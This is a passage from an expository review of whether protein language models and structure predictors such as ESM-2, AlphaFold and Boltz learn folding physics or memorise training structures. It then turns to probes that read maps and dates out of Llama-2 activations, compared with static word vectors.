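Since then, developers have built larger models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models*, list xTrimoPGLM with 100 billion weights and ESM-3 with 98 billion, though ESM-3 also learns from structures. ESM Cambrian, a successor to ESM-2 from December 2024, has at most 6 billion.

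Recent measurements suggest that more training compute still improves protein language models, but slowly. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) fitted the prediction loss of next-token models to a power of training compute and found an exponent of 0.020. If the loss follows this law exactly, ten times as much compute lowers it by only 4.5 per cent. The exponent was 0.038 for models that predicted units of a learned vocabulary instead of single amino acids, and it is about 0.05 for models of ordinary text. Only the exponents can be compared across these models, because a bit of loss means something different in each vocabulary.

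More data also helps, at least for some tasks. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, trained models on yearly snapshots of a sequence database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved over the period, though not with every addition of data, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit to the improvement.

Older scores may be too high, however, because test proteins often resemble training sequences. In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) tested models on 29 proteins that entered the structure database after the models' training data ended and had no close match among known sequences. Precision was 30 to 36 percentage points lower than on a standard test set. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper limit on the effect of overlap, since the new proteins may also be harder to predict.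 *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (2026) reports memorisation in RNA structure benchmarks.

Thorstenson also found that the contact signal collapsed in two models trained to predict from left to right. Next-token training may make contacts harder to extract than masked training does, but the two models also differed from the others in several ways.

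### Motif statistics or physics

A model could find contacts because it has learned how chains fold, or because it has stored which positions coevolve. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, tested which explanation holds for ESM-2. They also asked whether a model that stores coevolution keeps a table of couplings for each whole family or smaller tables for pairs of short stretches, called *motifs*, which can occur in many families.

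One argument that ESM-2 has not learned the physics of folding is that it does better on proteins with more relatives in its training data, although the forces that fold a protein do not depend on its relatives. This is good evidence that the model has not learned the physics completely, but a model that had learned some physics and also stored statistics would show the same pattern.

Their other argument used *isoforms*, alternative versions of a protein that cells can make from the same gene. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two of the usual helices. Losing them would expose water-repelling amino acids that the full protein buries, so the shortened chain probably does not keep its shape. ESMFold nevertheless predicted a structure within 0.81 ångströms of the same segment in full-length myoglobin. Predictions for the 18 isoforms tested, including AlphaFold2's, generally had this fault.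 Nobody has measured the real shapes of these isoforms, and the error could also come from the part of ESMFold that learned from solved structures.

To study ESM-2 without that part, Zhang and colleagues introduced the *categorical Jacobian*. For every position j and amino acid b, a protein language model outputs a score f(x)[j,b], which it then converts to a probability. The researchers replaced the amino acid at position i with each possible amino acid a in turn and recorded the change in every score:

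J[i,a,j,b] = f(x with a at position i)[j,b] − f(x)[j,b].

In the Potts example, changing E to K at position 30 lowers the score for K at position 95 by 1.39 and raises the score for E there by 1.39. The scores at position 140 do not change as long as position 95 stays the same. Subtracting the averages then returns the original couplings, +0.69 and −0.69. This works exactly for any Potts model, so researchers can compare couplings from ESM-2 with those from an alignment without needing any known structures. Unlike a probe, the method also shows that ESM-2 uses the dependencies to make its predictions.

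On 1,431 proteins, contacts predicted from the Jacobian of a 3-billion-weight ESM-2 had a precision of 0.80 over the top L/2 pairs, where L is the protein's length. A simple pairwise model, fitted separately to each family's alignment, reached 0.67, and a readout of ESM-2 trained on known contacts reached 0.87. The individual couplings from ESM-2 also resembled those of the pairwise model, and the resemblance grew with model size but levelled off between 150 million and 3 billion weights.

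Zhang and colleagues then tested how much of a protein's sequence ESM-2 needs to predict contacts. They masked everything except two segments of 11 amino acids each that touch in the folded protein, then gradually uncovered more. Uncovering the neighbours of the two segments was about three times as effective as uncovering random positions, whereas positions anywhere in the protein should have helped about equally if the model had to recognise the whole family. About 16 neighbours on each side were enough to recover half of the contacts, or about 30 for segments more than 100 positions apart.

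Predicted contacts often reappeared suddenly as more of the sequence was uncovered. In a starch-binding protein called SusD, two helices touch even though their centres are almost 200 positions apart in the sequence. ESM-2 did not predict this contact when 13 neighbours on each side were uncovered, but predicted it fully with 14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model looks up pairs of motifs. They do not entirely rule out that it also recognises whole folds, because the uncovered stretch may have helped it identify the protein.

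A rough calculation supports the idea that the model stores something compact. Suppose there are 20,000 protein families with an average length of 256. Each family has 32,640 pairs of positions with 400 couplings each, so storing every coupling would take 261 billion numbers. Storing only the couplings for pairs in contact, at about four contacts per position, would take about 4 billion. ESM-2's improvement tapers off at about 3 billion weights. The closeness of 3 billion to 4 billion may be a coincidence, because a network need not use one weight per coupling.

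These findings are strong evidence that ESM-2 does not simulate folding, but it still recovers contacts, even though no training sequence states which motifs touch. ESM-2 also assigns couplings to combinations of amino acids that never occur in a family's alignment, so it has learned more than a list of the pairs in its data.

### Few relatives and shared ancestry

Zhang and colleagues used only proteins with more than 1,000 sequences in their alignments, which are the easiest cases for any method based on coevolution. In smaller families, a model trained on all families has an advantage, because a pair of motifs that is rare in one family may be common elsewhere. Rao and colleagues found that ESM-1b predicted long-range contacts clearly better than Gremlin did when the alignment had fewer than 1,000 sequences, although ESM-1b's precision still tended to be lower for smaller families.

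ESMFold can be much less accurate when its language model predicts a protein's sequence poorly. On one protein in Lin and colleagues' harder test set, the language model's perplexity was 16.6, not far from random guessing. ESMFold reached a TM-score of 0.64 on that protein, while AlphaFold2, which also receives an alignment of related sequences as input, reached 0.93.

Even in a large family, positions that do not touch can be correlated because the sequences share ancestors. Suppose a family descends from two founders. By chance, one had K at two positions that do not touch, and the other had E at both. If little has changed since, an alignment might contain 50 sequences with KK and 50 with EE. The two positions are then perfectly correlated, more strongly than the touching pair above, but the correlation comes from only two independent events.

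Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022), in *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, measured how much shared ancestry among sequences reduces the accuracy of contact prediction. They fitted Potts models to 15 natural protein families and used them to generate artificial families, whose sequences were either independent or related by a realistic family tree. They counted the strongest couplings of the generating model as the true contacts. Adding the family tree reduced the accuracy of newly fitted Potts models two to three times as much as it reduced MSA Transformer's, a protein language model that takes a whole alignment as input.

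MSA Transformer may do better because it represents ancestry separately. Some of its attention heads compare sequences with one another, and Lupo and colleagues used them to predict the number of differences between two sequences (R² above 0.84 in every family). ESM-2 takes one sequence at a time, so this result does not directly apply to it. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers often confuse two different tasks, predicting amino acids from their surroundings and working out how a given set of sequences is related.

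### Proteins on a lattice

Errors in contact prediction are hard to explain for natural proteins, because nobody has a complete list of the shapes a chain might have taken instead. Jacquin, Gilson and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking inverse statistical approaches for protein structure and design*, avoided this problem with *lattice proteins*. These are imaginary chains of 27 amino acids that fill a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 sites. The researchers allowed 10,000 ways of threading the chain through the cube. The energy E(x,S) of a sequence x in a fold S is the sum of fixed energies for the pairs of amino acids that touch, and the probability that x takes fold S is

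e^(−E(x,S)) / Σ e^(−E(x,S′)),

where the sum covers all 10,000 folds S′. For each of four folds, they generated 50,000 sequences that take it with a probability of at least about 0.995. They then fitted Potts models to the sequences alone.

Each fold has 28 contacts. Of the 28 pairs with the strongest raw correlation, 16 to 20 were real contacts. When the researchers ranked pairs by coupling strength instead, using their most accurate fitting method, 24 or 25 of the top 28 were real.

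Competing folds explain most of the remaining errors. To a good approximation, the coupling between positions i and j is proportional to cᵢⱼ − c̄ᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ is 1 if the positions touch in the true fold and 0 otherwise, and c̄ᵢⱼ is the share of competing folds in which they touch, with closer competitors counting more. If two positions touch in both the true fold and its main competitors, a better match between them stabilises all of these folds alike, so selection hardly acts on the pair and the coupling is weak. This was typical of contacts with the site at the centre of the cube. If two positions touch only in a competing fold, selection favours amino acids that repel each other there, which makes that fold less stable and produces a strong coupling between positions that do not touch in the true fold.

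The usual score squares the couplings, so it treats attraction and repulsion alike. When Jacquin and colleagues scored each pair by how closely its couplings matched the true contact energies, 27 of the top 28 pairs were real contacts in all four folds. But computing this score requires the table of energies, which researchers would have to estimate for natural proteins.

The experiment also reproduced the problem of related sequences. Contact prediction got worse when the generated sequences stayed close to a single reference sequence. Giving less weight to near-duplicates restored much of the lost accuracy when the bias toward the reference was moderate, but not when it was very strong.

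### What random sequences would not contain

ESM-2, a protein language model trained only on sequences, can predict which amino acids touch. This shows that a predictor can do more than repeat what its training data states. However, the contacts can be inferred from that data, because they are the best explanation of correlations in the sequences. People often cite protein models as proof that prediction can teach a model things beyond its training text, but this example gives no reason to think that a model can exceed the information in its data.

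Suppose researchers trained the same network on strings of amino acids drawn at random with equal probability. No predictor could achieve a perplexity below 20 on new strings, so representing contacts would not improve the network's predictions. The strings would not depend on the laws of folding, so a learner could not discover those laws from them, although someone who already knew the physics could try to calculate how each chain would fold.

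Natural sequences are informative because selection has eliminated nearly all the alternatives. Jacquin and colleagues, for example, studied lattice proteins and estimated for two of the folds that fewer than one in ten billion possible sequences reliably take the fold.

A milder test would keep a natural family but shuffle each column of its alignment separately. In the example with K and E, each of the four combinations would then occur about 25 times. Every position would keep its mix of amino acids, but the couplings, which are the evidence of contact, would disappear. In the lattice experiment, sequences generated from such single-position frequencies were unlikely to fold correctly, whereas most of those from an accurate Potts model folded well. Jacquin and colleagues point to similar laboratory results for the WW domain, a natural protein segment of about 30 amino acids. About 30 per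 cent of artificial versions folded when they kept the correlations between positions, and almost none did when they kept only the single-position frequencies.

Contacts are also among the easier hidden causes to recover. They affect pairs of positions, which is why simple pairwise models already reach a precision of 0.67, compared with 0.80 for ESM-2. In a large protein family, thousands of sequences also reflect the same contact, whereas many facts about the world affect only a few sentences in a language model's training text, and in less regular ways.

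## Whether structure predictors learn physics or resemblance

ESM-2 learned about contacts from sequences alone. AlphaFold is a series of models that predict a protein's full three-dimensional structure. Google DeepMind trained them on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures solved by experiment. AlphaFold's accuracy on new proteins therefore shows that it can generalise from solved examples, but is not evidence that a model can recover structures from sequences alone. The solved structures also show which of two mirror-image folds is real, which a contact map cannot do.

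Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold learned something from these examples about the forces that fold a protein, or mostly matches new sequences to known structures that they resemble. The difference matters most for proteins unlike any in the archive.

### Inputs and outputs

AlphaFold2 receives a protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences. Users can add up to four *templates*, which are solved structures of related proteins. The first part of the network builds a table with a list of numbers for every pair of positions in the sequence. The network updates the entry for positions i and j using the entries for i and k and for j and k, because the distances between three points in space must be able to form a triangle. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* calls this kind of design a physical and geometric inductive bias, so the network did not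 have to learn all of its geometry from data. The second part turns the table into atomic coordinates. The network can then repeat the process with its prediction as an input, which is called *recycling*. AlphaFold2 also estimates the accuracy of its predictions.

In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) followed this table through the 48 layers of OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold2. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe for the distances in OpenFold's final prediction. The probes' R² rose from 0.50 to 0.93, and by layer 9 the decoded distances were good enough to reconstruct the overall fold of a typical protein. A network could fill in such a table by working out which shape has a low energy, by retrieving a known fold and refining it, or, as Khire and colleagues point out, by doing some of both.

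### Recognising a structure without finding it

A chain of amino acids settles into a shape with low energy. A program with an accurate energy function could in principle predict a structure from the sequence alone by searching for the lowest-energy shape, but there are far too many shapes to check them all. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold2 has learned an approximate energy function and needs the alignment of related sequences only to find the right region to search.

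To test this, they gave AlphaFold2 a sequence without an alignment and, as a template, a candidate structure called a *decoy*. They blanked out the decoy's own sequence and most of its side-chain atoms. They then scored the decoy by multiplying together AlphaFold2's two confidence estimates and the TM-score between the decoy and the structure AlphaFold2 returned.

The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ordered the decoys exactly by their true accuracy. AlphaFold2 averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network designed for this task, and 0.760 for the hand-made energy function of the program Rosetta. But without an alignment or a template, AlphaFold2 often could not find a good structure itself. Its own predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408, which usually means the wrong fold.

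A further experiment supports the idea that the search was the obstacle. Roney and Ovchinnikov used one copy of AlphaFold2 to generate candidates and another to score them, and kept adjusting the generator's input to raise the score. Predictions without an alignment improved clearly for 50 of 123 proteins.

AlphaFold2 might have ranked the decoys well because it had trained on the same proteins. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AlphaFold2 also outperformed every other method on proteins from CASP14, a 2020 prediction contest. But the experiment removes related sequences only from the input, and the weights still reflect training on a very large number of structures and alignments. A network that had learned which pieces of structure usually go with which pieces of sequence might also rank decoys well. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for a function that is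 best near the true structure and tracks how likely the sequence is to take a given shape.

Some evidence suggests that structure predictors use physical properties. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) altered the activations that represent electric charge, and the output structures changed in predictable ways. But opposite charges also explain many pairs of coevolving residues, so a network could use charge this way without learning a law of force.

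### Designed proteins

A protein designed from scratch has no evolutionary relatives, so a model can't get its structure from coevolution. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) examined Boltz-2 on one such protein, chignolin, which has only ten amino acids. Boltz-2 is a *co-folding model*, which predicts the structure of a protein together with any molecules that bind to it. Co-folding models start from random noise and turn it step by step into atomic coordinates, so each run can give a different structure.

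Boltz-2 predicted chignolin's fold correctly but greatly exaggerated its stability. Experiments show that chignolin is unfolded about 45 per cent of the time, while Boltz-2 produced a structure outside the folded state with a probability of only 0.0025 per cent. The free energy difference between two states is kT ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities and kT is a measure of thermal energy. This difference is 0.2 kT for the measured probabilities and 10.6 kT for those of Boltz-2. Even the correct fold is weak evidence that the model learned physics, since chignolin's solved structure is in the PDB.

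Hasyim found the same exaggeration in Src, a natural enzyme with an active and an inactive form. Boltz-2 produced only the inactive form, but the parts that varied most between its predictions were largely those that move when the enzyme becomes active (rank correlation 0.84). Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has both learned some physics and memorised structures.

### Proteins with two folds

Most proteins have one stable fold, so a model with a good energy function and a model that matches sequences to known folds will usually predict the same structure. Their predictions can differ for *fold-switching* proteins, in which part of the chain can take two very different shapes. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 on 92 of these proteins in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024).

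Both folds of all 92 proteins were in the PDB before the tested version of AlphaFold2 was trained, but more than 280,000 predictions with several methods captured both folds for only 32 of the proteins. AlphaFold 3 alone captured both folds for seven. Missing information explains only some of these failures. The alignments for 56 proteins contained coevolution evidence for both folds, but AlphaFold2 failed to predict both for 35 of them. Ranking predictions by AlphaFold2's confidence estimates made the results worse. With the most successful method, 30 per cent of all predictions matched neither known fold, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the highest-ranked predictions.

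Chakravarty and colleagues also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to the pairs of folds. It chose the lower-energy fold 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. This is a harder test than ranking decoys, because both candidates are real folds. A model could describe how energy varies around each fold well and still get wrong which fold has the lower energy. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* similarly concludes that AlphaFold's learned energy function probably resembles the natural one only near energy minima, even though AlphaFold's scores correlated with measured binding strengths for the protein LC8.

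The clearest case of memorisation is RfaH, a bacterial protein whose end segment can form either a bundle of helices or a flat sheet. In experiments, the segment forms a sheet when separated from the rest of the protein, so an accurate energy function would favour the sheet. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold2 only the segment's sequence, with no alignment and no recycling. All 25 predictions were helical, like the segment in one of the solved structures of the whole protein.

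Outside the training sets, the researchers had only seven suitable proteins, five of them distant relatives of RfaH. The models succeeded on one, the relative whose end segment is most similar to RfaH's. One of the failures was Sa1, an engineered protein that switches folds with temperature. Of 2,555 predictions, 98.8 per cent had the same fold and none had the other. Another was the human protein BCCIPα, whose sequence is 80 per cent identical to that of a protein with a very different structure. More than half of the predictions gave it the other protein's structure. (Laboratories have solved BCCIPα only while it was bound to a partner, so it may take a different shape on its own.)

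Seven proteins are too few to give a reliable success rate. In a follow-up, *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2024) used CFold, a version of the AlphaFold2 network trained on fewer structures. They too attribute AlphaFold2's successes with fold switchers to its training set. The review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that deep learning models still tend to predict a single dominant shape.

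### Pockets that should no longer bind

A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a *ligand*, and its position and shape in the protein's pocket are its *pose*. Many drugs are ligands, so drug designers want to know whether the pose a co-folding model predicts would respond to a change in the pocket. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They changed 11 amino acids in the pocket in three ways: to glycine, which removes most of the pocket's attraction to the ligand; to phenylalanine, whose bulk fills the pocket; and to amino acids with properties very different from the originals'.

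After changes to the binding pocket, four co-folding models, including AlphaFold 3, mostly kept ATP in or near its original position, sometimes with overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. More than half of the poses it had predicted correctly stayed the same after each kind of change. The changes did have some effect. Among its more confident predictions, 78 per cent were correct for the intact pocket, while 42 to 52 per cent kept the original pose after the changes.

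The glycine result counts less against the predictors than it seems to. In the researchers' physical simulations, ATP was bound 61 per cent of the time in the normal pocket and still 42 per cent of the time in the glycine pocket. It never stayed bound in the other two pockets, so only the predictions for those two clearly conflict with physics.

When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the molecule out of the pocket once the charge reached +3. The other two models hardly moved it. Hasyim found a stronger response in Boltz-2, which placed a drug in one pocket of the enzyme p38α when the drug was alone and in a different pocket when a competitor was present. Both placements matched the solved structures, but those structures were in Boltz-2's training set.

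The models' inputs may partly explain why they ignored the altered pockets. As Masters and colleagues note, changing a few amino acids in a long chain will probably leave the alignment and the templates the same, so most of what the network receives still describes the normal protein. The training data also contain very few examples of a ligand and a protein staying apart, which is the right answer for ATP and a ruined pocket. AlphaFold2's developers trained it to output the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, and a ligand that does not bind leaves no complex for a laboratory to solve.

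### Distance from the training set

Researchers often test a structure predictor on structures that laboratories solved after its training data ended. This *time split* guarantees that the test structures are new, but many are near-copies of old ones. In a *similarity-controlled split*, researchers group the test cases by how similar each is to its closest match in the training data. If accuracy falls as similarity decreases, either the model relies on resemblance or the unfamiliar cases are inherently harder.

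In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built such a test, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 complexes released after September 2021. They measured the similarity of two complexes by multiplying the fraction of the pocket they share by the overlap between their ligands' poses. If a test complex shares 90 per cent of its pocket with a training complex but the poses overlap by only 30 per cent, the similarity is 27 out of 100. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position on average and its contacts with the protein were accurate.

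All four models tested, including AlphaFold 3, became less accurate as similarity fell. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that, of 90 ligands with a similarity below 20, AlphaFold 3 got 29 per cent right and Protenix, a similar model, got 21 per cent. The successes at low similarity in Škrinjar and colleagues' test were mostly with common molecules that occur in many different proteins in the PDB, which suggests that varied examples help.

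The unfamiliar complexes were not harder in themselves. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional physics-based program the protein's true shape and the pocket's location, it did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training complexes. They also tried copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex and adjusting it slightly. For familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3 when they judged only the ligand's position. A blind contest on an antiviral drug target gave a similar result. According to *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility*, several co-folding entries exceeded 80 per cent, but a baseline built from known ligand poses reached about 70 per cent.

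The answer depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. A common rule treats a protein as new if its sequence is less than 40 per cent identical to any in the training set. Škrinjar and colleagues found many pairs below this threshold with the same fold, pocket and way of binding, so a model could pass such a test by copying. By their own measure, even complexes with a similarity of only 30 to 40 share, on average, more than 60 per cent of their sequence and 80 per cent of their pocket with the closest training complex. The models usually found the right pocket and struggled mainly with new poses in familiar pockets.

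The kind of similarity that matters may depend on the task. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined predictions of how strongly ligands bind to proteins. Accuracy depended on how well the training data covered the protein's family, and hardly at all on whether that data contained similar ligands. A test that controlled only for ligand similarity would therefore have missed the models' reliance on familiar protein families.

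Similarity to the training set does not fully determine whether a prediction is right. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) analysed existing predictions from seven models on Runs N' Poses, 25 for each complex a model covered. Agreement among the 25 predictions was a better guide to their accuracy than the models' own confidence or any of the three similarity measures tested, including Škrinjar and colleagues'.

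Newer models have improved unevenly. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1, but Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement on unfamiliar complexes. *Pearl* (2025), which introduces a model of the same name, attributes several of that model's errors, and Boltz-2's, to memorisation. For example, both models can place a ligand in the pocket most often occupied in the training data when it belongs in a different one.

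Isomorphic Labs (2026), the drug-design company that released AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, acknowledges the gap on unfamiliar complexes. It reports that its new system, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company has not disclosed how IsoDDE works, and a researcher at the drug company Takeda said it may have used private structures from industry. A co-developer of Boltz-2 doubts that private data were essential. If IsoDDE did train on private structures, the comparison is hard to interpret. The benchmark measures similarity only to public structures, so a complex in the least familiar group might have a close relative in IsoDDE's training set.

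### From proteins to text

Near-copies are a problem for tests of language models too. A question written after a model's training ended may still resemble one in the training text, so the model may answer it correctly without having learned a rule. The protein results also show that one success or failure reveals little about a whole network. AlphaFold2 ranks decoys well for most proteins, but it gives a memorized, wrong answer for the isolated segment of RfaH.

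Protein structure data and text are both selective. The PDB mostly contains stable folds and ligands that bind, and Boltz-2 overestimates how stable those folds are. Writers are more likely to mention a plane crash than a safe landing, so a model trained on text learns how often people write about events, which can differ greatly from how often the events happen.

The same forces act on every protein, so each solved structure is evidence about the same physical laws, and a model that learned those laws could use them for all proteins. The analogy with language models fails here because text also contains errors, fiction and opinion. A model that always gave the highest probability to the truth would predict novels, horoscopes and outdated textbooks badly. To predict text well, a model has to track what different writers believe or pretend, and next-token training does not label any of it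 as true. But true accounts of the same event tend to agree with one another, which gives a model some basis for telling them apart from false ones.

AlphaFold also trains directly on measured structures, while a language model only receives what people wrote about the world. But chemistry textbooks state that like charges repel, which a structure predictor has to infer from atomic coordinates. The co-folding models' trouble with charged ligands therefore does not show that a language model would lack this rule, although a language model might learn the rule and still fail to apply it.

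## Reading places and dates out of a language model

Places and dates have agreed numerical values, such as a city's latitude and longitude or the year a monarch died. This makes it easier to check how much a language model has learned about them than about most subjects, which have no agreed numerical form.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, extracted a map of the world from Llama-2, Meta's 2023 family of language models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, extracted a less precise version of the same map from lists of numbers that record only which words occur near each other. Researchers now disagree about what the first result showed.

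### Fitting a map to activations

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of a name, such as "Caspian Sea". In the smallest Llama-2, with 7 billion weights, each layer yields 4,096 numbers per name. The activations for all names form a table A with one row per name, and the true latitudes and longitudes form a table Y. *Ridge regression* then finds the coefficients

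Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

This is an ordinary least-squares fit with an added term in λ that penalises large coefficients. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of coefficients could memorise individual places. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation on the names used for fitting, and scored the probe on held-out names.

They did this for 39,585 places around the world, and for places in the United States and in New York City. For dates, they used the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. With the largest Llama-2, R² was 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for death years, but only 0.36 for New York City, where most of the places are obscure. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. More flexible, non-linear probes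 did hardly any better.

Many people read these maps as proof that language models learn more than word statistics. For example, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophy paper, argues that the clear layout of places and events suggests representations that "go beyond mere statistical associations".

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious worry about their own probes. The model might store only which country a place is in, with a separate direction in its activations for each country. A probe could then multiply each country's direction by the country's average latitude and add up the results. It would put every French town in the middle of France, and the geometry would come entirely from fitting the probe. To test this, they refitted the probes with one whole country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer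 to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would score 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put places in the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a spatial representation, since the model might also have features for regions that cross borders.

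In *Muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a correlation with location is not a map. The published map put dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic. His co-author Ernest Davis strongly doubted that the model would use those positions if asked for the distance from one of those cities to another. Davis also noted that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees rather than a circle.

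The probe may cause some of these faults. Ridge regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, and the average longitude of the world's places lies east of America, so the probe tends to place a badly predicted American city in the ocean. The open line also follows from the linear formula. In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues fitted probes to two smaller models by minimising distance over the globe instead of error in degrees, and got a more recognisable map. Davis's question about use is harder to answer.

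### What fixed word vectors can do

A *static word embedding* gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector, computed from which words occur near it. The vector for "sharp" is the same in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz used three widely used sets of these vectors, with 300 numbers per word, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, without running the names through a network. He used the same probes, places, historical figures and held-out names as Gurnee and Tegmark.

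R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. When Barenholtz repeated the original experiment with the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, R² was clearly higher, at 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

An average of word vectors is the same for London in England and London in Ontario, so Barenholtz also used vectors for Wikipedia articles. Each article has its own vector, computed from the words around links to it and from the articles it shares links with. These vectors are still static, but each represents one identified place or person. The table gives Barenholtz's results for the held-out names that have such a vector. Pythia is another family of open language models.

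| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

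The article vectors have about the same R² as Pythia on places, and their R² on death years is nearly as high as Llama-2's. But Pythia's median error on places is half that of the article vectors. The two measures can differ because R² depends on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong side of the globe can cancel out much better precision on all the others. Both language models are far more accurate on a typical place than any of the static vectors.

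Barenholtz then tested how high R² could get if each place's position were predicted from its country alone, using the average position of that country's places in the fitting data. These predictions score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. For historical figures, predicting from the century alone scores 1.00 after rounding, because the dates span nearly 3,000 years. Scores like Gurnee and Tegmark's therefore don't require a model to represent where places lie within a country or where dates fall within a century.

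Most of Llama-2's advantage over averaged word vectors comes from getting the country or century right. Within countries, its predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no method puts people in a meaningful order.

The low correlation within countries partly reflects how the probe was fitted. Only 4 per cent of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so predicting it well barely improves the overall fit of a probe for the whole world. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55. R² fell to 0.01, but a correlation of 0.55 on 4 per cent of the variation allows little more (0.55² × 0.04 ≈ 0.01). Removing whatever the GloVe vectors could still predict lowered the correlation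 only to 0.46. Llama-2's activations thus contain some information about location within countries that averaged word vectors do not, though Barenholtz did not run this test with the article vectors.

Barenholtz also ran a harder test, leaving out a whole continent, and every method failed. R² was negative for both coordinates, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history instead, the static vectors again scored below zero, while Pythia reached 0.11 and Llama-2 0.19.

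To find out what a probe on static vectors picks up, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are closer to those of place names further east, west or south. Eastern places are closer to "learnt", "organising" and "privatisation", because British spelling is common in English writing about them. Western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. Southern places are closer to "mozambican" and "dengue".

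The same method undermines some claims about inner states. Other researchers had found that the activations of 25 language models separate sentences about pain from matched sentences about fear, sadness or nothing in particular. The activations correctly rank a random pain sentence against a random control 91 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 85 to 88 per cent for averaged word vectors. Averaged word vectors also picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 per cent of short stories that a language model wrote under instructions never to name the emotion, since a story about grief still uses other words associated with grief.

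Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe, even on held-out names, is not enough to distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, and wants researchers to report how static vectors perform alongside every such result. The paper does not conclude that language models lack a model of the world. The comparison unfairly favored the article vectors, because a language model has to identify each place from its name, and because both the vectors and the place names come from Wikipedia. The largest model tested was small even for 2023, and the comparison does not cover experiments that change a model's activations.

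### Why word counts contain a map

Psychologists had known for years that word counts contain geographic information. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, took the 50 largest cities in the United States and measured how similar the contexts of their names were in newspaper text. They used these similarities to place the cities in a two-dimensional layout, with more similar cities closer together, and the coordinates correlated with the cities' longitudes and latitudes. Counting how often two cities occurred together also worked. People write about neighbouring cities together because they share rivers, sports leagues, storms and commuters.

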